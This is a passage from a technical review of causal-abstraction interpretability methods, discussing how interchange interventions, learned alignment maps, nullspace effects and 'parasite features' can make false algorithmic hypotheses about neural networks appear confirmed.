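If the true algorithm was on the original list, all the remaining candidates now agree with it on every permitted intervention within the limit. The procedure can stop with more than one candidate left, and the analyst can check the stopping condition without knowing which candidate is true.

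In the addition example, the list is the six rows of the first table, and the source (1,9,3) is enough to tell them apart. If the network output 18, only X+Y would remain. If it output 9, every candidate would be wrong, and the analyst would know that the list was incomplete. With the source (1,5,3), however, a site that held only Z would produce 9, which is also the prediction for the whole sum, so the analyst would keep the whole sum as a candidate without noticing the error.

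Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers. Each image showed three handwritten digits whose ink color varied with the size of the digit, so a network could get the right answer from either shape or color. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But when the experimenters edited one digit in an image, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time. Testing on more unedited images would not have revealed this, because shape and color always agreed in them. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to.

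The certificates held whenever the true explanation was among the listed candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that all the candidates relied on, some certificates were worthless, and nothing in the results indicated this. Twenty additional random interventions detected 69% of the worthless certificates. This is a serious limitation for language models, where nobody can list all the plausible algorithms. But extra random tests take little compute, and even a short list of rivals is better than none.

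The guarantee also assumes that the system's answers are exact. A trained network might follow an algorithm on only 95% of swaps, and a rule that discards a candidate after one miss would soon discard even the best candidate. An analyst could instead choose a batch of distinguishing pairs at each step and compare the candidates' hit rates.

### Discarding the inputs that the network gets wrong

Analysts often unintentionally remove useful pairs by keeping only inputs that the network answers correctly. *MIB* requires a correct answer on both the base and the source. Tao and colleagues apply a looser filter, keeping mainly settings with accuracy above 0.7.

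The stricter filter can remove much of the data. Mueller and colleagues report that Llama-3.1 8B has an accuracy of 96% on two-digit addition and Gemma-2 2B has 65%. If mistakes on the base and the source were independent, 92% of random pairs would pass the filter for Llama and 42% for Gemma. A comparison of the two models would then cover much less of the task for Gemma than for Llama.

Keeping only the inputs that the model answers correctly would remove many of the most informative ones. Llama answers 82% of the months questions correctly when the offset is at most 12, and Feucht and colleagues found that most of its mistakes occur when the answer wraps around to the start of the year. In those questions the plain sum exceeds 12, so it differs from the number of the correct month. For example, a sum of 14 corresponds to February, which is month 2. When the answer stays within the same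 year, the sum and the month number are the same.

Filtering out the questions that Llama answered wrongly would have hidden why it often failed. Llama fails on questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?", where the sum is 10 + 20 = 30. Copying the internal state from wrongly answered questions into addition prompts produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

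*Programmable Semantic Interventions* avoids the filter by taking the expected answer from the network itself. The analyst lists the possible answers and specifies how a swap should transfer them, and the method reads the network's probability for each answer, right or wrong. The analyst can then pair bases and sources at random. On science questions, a subspace trained this way matched the network's actual answers, including its mistakes, better than one trained on the correct answers.

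Basing labels on the model's final answer works well if a mistake arises at or before the site. If it arises later, the answer doesn't reliably show what the site holds. When Llama computes 30 but names the wrong month, a label based on that month would count 30 as a miss, even though the swap moved the sum correctly. Another option is to keep the algorithm's labels and score correctly and wrongly answered inputs separately, as Wu and colleagues did for Alpaca. A low score on the wrongly answered inputs doesn't show where the mistake arose, but keeping those inputs allows a further test that could find it.

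## Whether a false hypothesis can fail when the alignment is learned

Well-chosen pairs reliably separate two algorithms only if both are tested with the same swap. DAS doesn't meet this condition because it trains an alignment map on the labels of the algorithm under test. Each algorithm is tested with the map that fits it best, so the later layers receive a different hidden state for each one.

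The reported score is therefore a maximum. If Φ is the class of maps that the search may use, the score of an algorithm *H* is

$$\mathrm{score}(H)=\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\ \mathrm{IIA}(H,\phi)$$

A false hypothesis fails only if every alignment map in Φ fails, and enlarging Φ can't lower the best score on the training pairs. Scoring on new pairs exposes a map that has memorized its training pairs, but not one that has learned a general rule for producing the labels.

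### A map that computes the variable itself

For example, suppose a network has inputs *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and its hidden layer just copies them into two neurons. The later layers output true if exactly one of these neurons is above 0.5. An analyst claims that the hidden layer already holds the answer, *a* XOR *b*, as a variable.

If we swap either neuron alone, the hypothesis scores 0.5. No rotation makes every swap succeed. With (0,0) as the base, the sources (1,0) and (0,1) should both turn the output true. For a rotation by angle θ, the first requires cos²θ > 0.5 and the second requires sin²θ > 0.5. Since cos²θ and sin²θ add up to 1, at least one of these swaps fails.

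A non-linear map can simply relabel the four hidden states:

| Hidden state (*a*, *b*) | New coordinates (*a* XOR *b*, *b*) |
|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) |
| (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (0,1) | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | (0,1) |

With (0,0) as the base and (0,1) as the source, replacing the base's first new coordinate with the source's gives (1,0). The map converts this back to the hidden state (1,0), and the network outputs true, as predicted. The output matches the prediction for all 16 pairs, so the hypothesis gets an IIA of 1.

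But the map computed XOR when it re-expressed the hidden state; the network hasn't computed it at this layer. When the map converted the result back, it produced a hidden state from which the later layers would give the right answer.

### Why any algorithm can fit

Sutter and colleagues prove that this trick works very generally. If the analyst allows any invertible map, every algorithm that solves a task is an input-restricted abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

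- **The inputs can be numbered.** One could list them as first, second, third and so on, which is true of texts and of digital images.
- **No layer loses information about the input.** Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state.
- **Every answer stays reachable.** At each layer, some hidden state leads the rest of the network to each possible output, without a tie.
- **The network is big enough.** It has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that respects which variable depends on which, and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
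- **The network solves the task.**

Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same hidden state. The third assumption can fail because some language models may be unable to rank certain words first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

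The proof builds a map one layer at a time:

1. Give every hidden state that an input produces its own set of new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate is enough to identify the state. This is possible because the states can be numbered, while a coordinate can take any real value.
2. Reserve one coordinate for each variable at that layer, and leave at least one for everything else.
3. Consider what a swap does. The variable's coordinate now identifies the source and the remaining coordinates identify the base. No undisturbed run produces this mixture, so the map is still free to send it anywhere.
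4. Work out the algorithm's prediction for this base and source, and send the mixture to an unused hidden state from which the later layers give that answer. There are always enough of these, because small changes to one such state leave the output the same.

For the pair from the first worked example, with base (1,1,0,5) and source (1,2,4,4), the left-equality hypothesis predicts true and the first-object hypothesis predicts false, so one of them would fail in a fixed test. Here, the learned left-equality map sends the mixture to a state that produces "true", and the learned first-object map sends it to one that produces "false". Both hypotheses therefore pass, and even carefully chosen pairs can't separate them.

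The theorem shows only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting, because building it requires perfect knowledge of the network and of every hidden state involved. It also relies on coordinates with unlimited precision, but a 32-bit coordinate has only about 4.3 billion possible values, too few to give every possible text its own number. Whether the problem matters in practice therefore depends on what a map of realistic size can learn.

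### Three algorithms and three kinds of map

Sutter and colleagues first repeated the original DAS experiment on hierarchical equality. Each object was a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of new inputs correctly. They tested the same three algorithms as the 2023 alignment paper. One used both equalities, one used only the left equality, and one used the first object.

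They compared three kinds of map. Because the identity map leaves the neurons unchanged, they searched for the best groups of neurons by adding one neuron at a time. The linear map was an orthogonal matrix, as in ordinary DAS. The non-linear map was a ten-layer reversible network, built so that its output exactly determines its input. They generated 1,280,000 training swaps for each algorithm and scored the maps on 10,000 new swaps.

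| Map | Both equalities, or the left one alone | First object |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | generally the lowest scores | about 50% |
| Linear | a large drop in the third layer | about 50% |
| Non-linear | nearly perfect in every layer | about 50% |

An analyst using a linear map would conclude that the early layers hold the equalities and that the network has combined them by the third layer. The non-linear map doesn't support this conclusion because its results don't distinguish the layers. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether the third layer holds the equalities in a complicated form or the non-linear map reconstructed them.

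A network with random weights is a clearer test, because it has learned nothing about equality. With the most complex map, the algorithm with both equalities still scored above 80% IIA in such a network's first layer. As training went on, simpler maps also reached higher scores.

Only the first-object hypothesis stayed near chance even with the non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that a perfect map exists, so they investigated this failure in an appendix. The map scored no more than 55% even on the 1,280,000 swaps it was trained on. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it got more than 99% of them right. They conclude that the reversible network was probably too small for the complicated function that the proof describes.

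Their measurements of the hidden states suggest why this hypothesis is harder. In the third layer, the closest hidden states from inputs with the same two equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest from inputs with different equalities were about 0.015 apart, roughly 45 times as far. A map can therefore recover an equality fairly easily, but to recover the first object it has to magnify tiny differences, and it must then compare that object with the base's second object.

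So a false hypothesis can still fail with a non-linear map, at least one of this size. But the failure is hard to interpret. If a low score may only mean that the map was too small, it is weak evidence against the hypothesis, and the analyst can always try a bigger map.

### Perfect scores in untrained language models

The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models released with copies from many stages of training. The task was indirect object identification. Given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Replacing its value with the value from a source text in which the first person gives should change the answer for this base text to "Kristi".

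Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and swapped activations at the middle layer. Only the two largest models learned the task. With a non-linear map, however, the algorithm reached 100% IIA in untrained models of every size. It also aligned with the fully trained versions of the two smaller models, which can't do the task, though less well than with their untrained versions.

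The largest model started to solve the task only around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores later in training. The linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

These scores came from new swaps, so the maps hadn't just memorized the training pairs. But the scores may have depended on familiar names, since a map trained on one set of names did badly when tested on another.

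The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because it assumes a network that solves the task. Sutter and colleagues note that a network that fails the task can't exactly match an algorithm that solves it. This mismatch can be checked with little compute by copying a prompt's own state into its own run. Because an alignment map is invertible, this swap changes nothing, and an untrained model keeps giving its usual wrong answer. Yet copying from a different prompt with the same value of the variable produces the right name. The algorithm predicts the same output for both swaps, so one of its predictions must fail.

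A score of 100% can hide this because ordinary test pairs almost never use the same input twice. Comparing IIA with the model's accuracy on undisturbed runs exposes it. If IIA is far higher, the map must be supplying answers that the model doesn't have. The comparison can't help when the network solves the task, which is the case the theorem covers and the one analysts usually study.

### Allowing only linear maps

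The simplest reply is to restrict Φ to rotations. The theorem needs a map that can send each mixture to any chosen state, and a rotation can't do that. The restriction also has some basis in how networks compute, since later layers begin by taking weighted sums of hidden values and can therefore easily read a variable that lies along a direction.

Sutter and colleagues are sympathetic to this reply. They are inclined to think that the linear map describes the model better, because the linear score in Pythia followed the model's accuracy, but they say they can't justify this formally. The linear score also sometimes exceeded the accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task.

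The restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and it isn't always true. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) gives a counterexample. In it, Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a single hidden state, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. Once a network has read the whole sequence, its hidden state must contain every symbol and that symbol's position.

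The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace. To test it, they used a variant of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each position gets. The second was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighboring symbols. Both worked in large networks, but neither worked in the smallest:

| Size of hidden state | Accuracy on the task | One subspace per position | One subspace per neighboring pair | "Onion" intervention |
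|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The last column tests an idea that came from looking inside the network. In the small networks, the gates that let new symbols into the hidden state closed gradually as the sequence went on. Csordás and colleagues guessed that each symbol has one direction regardless of its position, and that the position determines how large its contribution is. With made-up sizes, the sequence *b*, *d*, *a* would produce the hidden state

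$$h = e_b + 0.1\,e_d + 0.01\,e_a$$

where *e* with a subscript is the vector for that symbol. The largest contribution determines the first output, *b*. The network then receives *b* as its next input, removes its contribution, and is left with *d* as the largest. They compare this to peeling an onion. No linear subspace contains only the second symbol, because every direction cuts through all the layers.

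To change the second symbol from *d* to *c*, we add 0.1(*e*_c − *e*_d). Csordás and colleagues learned the symbol vectors and the sizes from data. In the two smallest networks, this intervention produced the expected sequence 83–87% of the time. When they removed most of the dependence on position, accuracy fell to 21%.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the test of one subspace per position changes about half of the symbols at once, while the onion test changes one. But the test of neighboring pairs also changes one symbol, and it failed completely in the small networks. DAS itself wasn't the problem at this size, because it succeeded on equally small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs.

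An analyst who allowed only linear maps would therefore have rejected the correct claim that the hidden state stores each symbol by position. With linear maps, a low score can mean that the hypothesis is wrong or that the network uses a nonlinear code. A high score can also mislead, since *Parasite Features* (2026) found that linear maps can link causally unrelated features to imitate a hypothesized variable.

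But the onion intervention also shows that a non-linear map can be restricted. For a hidden state of 64 numbers, it has 2,176 learned values, about as many as the 2,016 degrees of freedom in a rotation of the same space. It succeeded because it had the right form, which the researchers took from the behavior of the gates. An analyst who can justify a particular non-linear map in this way avoids much of the problem that Sutter and colleagues describe.

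Even then, a high score doesn't show which code the network uses. The onion intervention reached 0.94 in the largest network, where intervening on one linear subspace per position worked perfectly. Csordás and colleagues think the onion intervention can imitate the large networks because those networks' gates also close in order of position. They don't know whether onion codes occur in transformers, and they acknowledge that the onion code suits reading a sequence in order but not looking up an arbitrary item.

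The counterexample may be rare among the models that people most want to understand. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. But most of the methods in use could only have found linear representations, which weakens this evidence.

### Comparing with an untrained network

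Another reply is to keep the flexible map and run the same search on a network with random weights. If the hypothesis scores as well on the random network, the score is not evidence of what the trained network learned. For the largest Pythia model, this comparison disqualifies the eight-layer map, whose score is nearly perfect before and after training. The linear map passes because its score rose as the model learned the task.

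This is a good minimum requirement, and Sutter and colleagues' results show how badly a study can go wrong without it. But it tests whether training made a difference, not whether the network uses the variable. Training the equality network moved the hidden states of inputs with the same equalities closer together. A map could therefore find the equalities more easily in the trained network's third layer, even if the remaining layer no longer used them separately.

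The difference between the two scores can also be misleading in the other direction. In the two smallest Pythia models, the fully trained version scored lower than the untrained one. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training squeezed the hidden states into a few directions, which would make the necessary information harder for the map to extract. An untrained network can be an unusually easy target because its random weights preserve so much of the input, so its score isn't a neutral baseline.

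The comparison with an untrained network doesn't help with the small recurrent networks either. It can show that a high score is meaningless, but the linear maps scored only 0–1% after training. It can't show that the analyst chose the wrong kind of map.

### Giving the map arbitrary labels

The third reply comes from the older debate about probes. In a control task, the researcher replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones and retrains the probe. A probe that learns these just as well could have learned almost any labels, so its success on the real ones means little. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied the same idea to alignments in *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of interventions on linguistic tasks.

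A control task for hierarchical equality might use random labels. The two equalities have four combinations of values in the base and four in the source, which makes 16 kinds of pair. The experimenter labels each kind true or false by coin toss, trains the map on these labels, and scores it on new pairs. The results support the hypothesis only to the extent that the map scores higher with the hypothesis's real labels than with the random ones.

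The control task would detect a completely unrestricted map, which would fit the coin tosses perfectly, and it would also detect simple memorization. The reversible network that learned 1,000 first-object swaps could probably have learned 1,000 arbitrary labels too, in which case its 99% on those swaps would be useless as evidence.

A map can fail the control task and still fit a false variable, because many false variables are simple. In the XOR example, suppose we allow only the 24 maps that relabel the four hidden states with the four possible codes. Leaving out pairs with the same base and source, there are 12 pairs, so the coin tosses can come out in 4,096 ways. The maps can perfectly match at most 24 of these. Almost every control task would therefore suggest that the maps are safely limited, but one of the maps gives a perfect score to the false claim that the copying layer holds XOR.

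When the score is low, neither control tasks nor untrained networks help the analyst tell whether the hypothesis or the map is at fault. In the small recurrent networks, for example, a linear map would presumably fail on the arbitrary labels as well as the real ones.

| Reply | False success it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maps only | The map in the theorem and the XOR relabeling | Correct variables in a non-linear code, and false ones that a rotation can build |
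| Untrained network | Maps that succeed without any learning by the network | Variables that training made easy to recover but that later layers don't use |
| Arbitrary labels | Maps that can fit almost any labels | Maps that can compute only simple variables |

The three replies fail in different ways, so using them together is better than relying on one. Reporting the score for several sizes of map, as Sutter and colleagues did for Pythia, would also help. If a hypothesis needs an eight-layer map that works equally well on random weights, readers should discount it heavily. But there is no agreed rule for how much accuracy should justify how much complexity.

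### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers debated a similar question about physical systems and computation in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of every finite automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed number of states) that has no input or output. John Searle claimed that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes both claims and connects them to Chalmers's question of what makes a rock compute something rather than everything.

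A rock can be said to have run a program if one chooses the description of its states afterwards. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A in three seconds. The rock is in a slightly different physical state at each second, so one can define "A" as its first or third state and "B" as its second, and the rock then also goes through A, B, A.

David Chalmers answered that a real implementation needs more structure. He described a computation's state as a list of components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the components do, including in situations that didn't happen. The labels on the rock don't meet this standard, because they describe only one sequence of events and don't determine what would have happened if the rock had been in another state.

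Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues have effectively produced a stronger version of Putnam's rock argument, one that applies even though interchange interventions test this kind of what-if claim. In Sutter and colleagues' theorem, almost any algorithm can be given an alignment that has separate coordinates for the variables and makes the right prediction for every permitted swap. The theorem is still narrower than Putnam's result, because it applies only to networks that solve the task, keep all the information about their input and have enough room for the algorithm.

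Geiger and colleagues largely accept the conclusion. They consider abstraction with unrestricted maps a suitable minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, because it guarantees that an experimenter could in principle control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that a claim of this kind can be true without explaining anything. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training, and a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to help with that.

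This position is consistent, but it gives up a lot. In the XOR example, the experimenter controls the output only because the map computes XOR. The proof guarantees control in the same way, with a map that first computes the desired answer and then installs a state that produces it. Someone who already knows the answer doesn't need the algorithm's variables to control the output.

They are also somewhat reassured that such maps are hard to find, saying that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn them even with reversible networks of several layers. That is true of the first-object algorithm, but for the two algorithms with equalities, the reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps in every layer. In Pythia, they did so before the model had learned anything.

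The earlier claim in *Causal Abstraction* that such hypotheses can meet a high standard of falsification therefore holds only if the analyst fixes the alignment, or at least limits the class of maps for a reason that doesn't depend on the score. If the class of maps is unrestricted and the network meets the theorem's assumptions, no set of swaps could count against any algorithm that solves the task.

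## Whether a linear alignment can create a variable the network does not use

Limiting the alignment map to rotations blocks the proof for unrestricted maps, but a rotation can still produce a false match by a simpler route. Swapping the value along a direction changes the output only if the source and base differ along that direction and the output depends on it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that these two properties can come from unrelated directions. The value along a *disconnected* direction differs between inputs but has no effect on the output. A *dormant* direction can affect the output, but its value is nearly the same on every input. Swapping along either one alone has little or no effect. But if the source and base differ along the disconnected direction, a swap along the direction halfway between the two also moves the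 activation along the dormant direction, which can change the output.

### Two useless directions that work together

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden neurons:

$$(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad \text{output}=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3$$

Neuron *h*₃ carries the input to the output. Neuron *h*₁ is disconnected because its outgoing weight is zero, and *h*₂ is dormant because it stays at 0 in every ordinary run. Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5.

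| Direction swapped | Hidden state after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last two rows agree for every possible pair of inputs, so both directions have an IIA of 1 and DAS could return either. Yet the network never uses *h*₂ when it runs without an intervention.

### The order of two names in GPT-2

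Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model must finish a sentence with the name that appeared only once. A transformer layer has attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their results to the *residual stream*, a running total that later layers read. Wang and colleagues had already found that heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this record to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes very little to the task.

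Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the order of the names at each of two sites, the hidden neurons of that MLP and the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the *nullspace* of the MLP's output weights. The researchers split the MLP direction into a part inside the nullspace and a part perpendicular to it, then swapped activations along each part separately.

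The residual stream has no comparable nullspace, because later components together read all of it. The substitute was the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads use to compute their attention patterns.

Each base and source differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should always make GPT-2 choose the wrong name, and swapping at a site that has no effect on the output would score 0. The experimenters also measured how much the swap reduced GPT-2's log-odds preference for the right name. On this measure, 0% means no change and 100% means that GPT-2 on average no longer prefers either name.

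| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part outside the nullspace | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part inside the nullspace | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the three heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
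| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

GPT-2 typically gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% still leaves the right name about 6.5 times as likely, which explains why such a large shift flips so few answers.

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its useless part is removed, and swapping the whole MLP state doesn't help at all. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. These results come from names, objects, places and sentence templates that DAS hadn't seen in training, so simple memorization doesn't explain them.

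The most persuasive evidence against the MLP direction comes from a further control, in which the experimenters replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. DAS still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect, so the direction it found in the original MLP need not be something GPT-2 learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect the same effect in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such an MLP reads the information from the residual stream, and its hidden state will usually still separate the inputs within the nullspace. Its output weights can also push the residual stream in any direction, including the one the later component reads. Both halves of the false direction are therefore available even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

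Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. A swap along one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the direction's part in the nullspace. This may explain why Hase and colleagues had found that ROME edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. ROME edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 such an edit closely resembles an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention almost completely fails without its part in the nullspace.

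### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept most of these measurements but reject the word "illusion". Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the paper they reply to, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version attributes the effect to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions and notes that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

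Wu and colleagues argue that the nullspace check would also reject correct explanations. Everyone agrees that *h*₃ carries the input in the three-neuron network, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a part in the nullspace, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part outside it, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along (0, 0.4, 0.2), with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, gives an output of only 1.8, so the check would count *h*₃ as an illusion.

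This calculation is wrong for the check that Makelov and colleagues describe, because swapping along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. With the vector rescaled, the swap gives 5, and *h*₃ passes. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, though Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the discrepancy larger.

Even with the correction, the check can't separate the two explanations in this example. The halfway direction also passes, because a network with a single output number has only one direction at right angles to its nullspace. GPT-2 has 768 such dimensions, so the check is less limited there.

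The reply's broader point doesn't depend on this arithmetic. Inputs naturally produce variation in a nullspace, and nothing requires a network's representations to stay out of it, so a nullspace component alone doesn't make a direction suspect. The direction in the MLP is suspect because most of its effect depends on that component.

Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% differently. They regard it as a failure to find the variable, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right. When they repeated the experiment, they got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. In their view, IIA correctly showed that the alignment had failed, while the log-odds measure made it look like a partial success. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, that measure gives a reduction of about 50% even though the answer stays the same.

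Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure by pointing out that several components often contribute to one decision. Three components that each shifted the preference by 47% could together flip the answer. This is a good reason to report the measure alongside IIA, but someone who had reported only IIA would not have claimed to find the order of the names in the MLP.

The objection to the experiment with facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With a single pair, the high-level model is just "return the source's answer", and a direction that does this may not work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues think DAS should be trained on many pairs and tested on new ones.

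The remaining disagreement is about what it means for a component to contain a variable. One could say that the layer-8 MLP contains two subspaces for the order of the names, whose effects normally cancel out, and that DAS changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede that their measurements can't rule out this description. They also show that, after a rotation of the three-neuron network's hidden state, the halfway direction looks like the proper one, while the other two directions form a pair, one disconnected and one dormant, that combine to give *h*₃.

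They reply that such exact cancellation would be surprising in every MLP between two communicating components, and that it appears with random weights too. They also assume that the boundaries between heads and MLPs are meaningful, since these components do visibly different jobs. This seems the better reading, though it rests on plausibility.

The experiment on names showed how an alignment can create a variable, but its IIA was so low that few analysts would have believed the result. *Parasite Features* provides examples that are much harder to dismiss.

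### How an alignment map joins two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features*, whose team includes several people from Sutter and colleagues' earlier study, starts with an invented rule of English grammar in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

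A language model that knows English has a direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, which it needs for choosing between "he" and "she". It also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The definitions are:

- A *discriminative direction* separates the hidden states into two groups according to some property of the input, with a clear margin between them.
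- A *steering direction* controls some aspect of the output. If the hidden state lies far enough one way, the network gives one answer, and if it lies far enough the other way, it gives the alternative.

An alignment map finds a *parasite feature* when it uses a difference along a discriminative direction to move the state along a causally unrelated steering direction. The paper states that it has no precise definition of "causally unrelated", but it treats either of two conditions as sufficient: the properties associated with the two directions are unrelated in the data, or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the decision that the steering direction controls.

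In effect, the map attaches a probe to a steering vector. Interchange interventions were originally recommended partly because probes and steering each reveal little about how a network reasons, so it is a problem that a swap can pass the test by combining the two.

The construction depends on what an invertible linear map does when the analyst swaps one coordinate. The new hidden state is always

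$$h'=h_b+\langle r,\;h_s-h_b\rangle\,w$$

The map measures the difference between source and base along the direction *r*, then adds *w* times that difference to the base. With a rotation, *r* and *w* must be the same unit vector. A general linear map can measure along one direction and add an arbitrarily long vector that points mostly along another. When the discriminative and steering directions are at right angles, the proof sets *r* to the discriminative direction and *w* to that direction plus λ times the steering direction.

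The theorem says that such a map exists under three conditions:

1. There is a steering direction for the output.
2. There is a discriminative direction for the input.
3. The two directions aren't parallel, and each group of inputs is compact enough. A push that carries a state from one answer to the other must not be so strong that the small differences within a group also change the answer.

To illustrate the third condition with invented numbers, suppose the gender coordinate lies between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine subjects and between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine ones. Suppose also that every subject is singular, with a number coordinate of −3, and that the verb is singular if the number coordinate is below −1 and plural if it is above 1. The theorem then allows any λ between about 2.2 and 10.

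With λ = 4, swapping from a feminine source at (1, −3) into a masculine base at (−1, −3) gives (1, 5), and the verb becomes plural. Two feminine subjects differ by at most 0.2 in gender, so a swap between them moves the number coordinate by at most 0.8, and the verb stays singular.

The theorem also requires that the network already give the algorithm's answers, though it doesn't list this condition. The proof relies on this condition when it assumes that leaving the output unchanged is correct for two inputs from the same group. In this last case, the invented rule predicts a plural verb when the base and source are both feminine, but the network keeps its singular one, so copying any feminine sentence into its own run would refute the rule. The theorem therefore covers addition in a model that adds correctly, but it doesn't strictly cover the gender rule.

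A second theorem covers rotations. Since a rotation can't amplify the push, it needs the discriminative difference to be large compared with the distance the state must travel. In the invented example, a rotation would move the masculine base only to (0, −2), and the verb would stay singular. The gender coordinates would have to be beyond 4 in either direction for the rotation to work. The required direction is halfway between the discriminative and steering directions, just as in the three-neuron network. (The printed proof subtracts the steering direction where it should add it, which pushes the answer the wrong way, but changing the sign repairs it.)

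### Gender controlling a verb's number

The researchers tested the gender rule on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. They compared an ordinary rotation with a slightly richer map, which rotates the hidden state and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The analyst swaps only the first of those two coordinates. As trained, the extra step has three adjustable numbers, but it also lets training choose a second direction that a one-coordinate rotation would ignore.

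They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs, swapping at the last token of the subject. When the two subjects had the same gender, they trained the map to leave the preference for singular or plural unchanged, which avoids the conflict with the theorem. The richer map had a strong effect in many layers, with its best result in layer 4. The rotation had a weaker but noticeable effect.

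Two other models gave a mixed picture. In each model's best layer, the swaps multiplied the odds of the verb form that the rule predicts by these factors:

| Model | Rotation | Richer map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | about 13 | about 12 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | about 8 | about 17 |

The rotation was as effective as the richer map in GPT-2 medium, so it may have found a parasite by itself, a possibility the researchers leave open. These factors have the same limitation as the log-odds in the dispute over GPT-2, because multiplying the odds of "are" by 13 doesn't change the model's choice if "is" was 50 times as likely.

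The effect also occurs outside grammar. The researchers used the richer map to link a review's topic to its sentiment in Llama-3.1 8B, so that food pushed the model toward "negative" and entertainment toward "positive", regardless of the adjectives. On new sentences, swaps between the two topics multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37.

### The carry in two-digit addition

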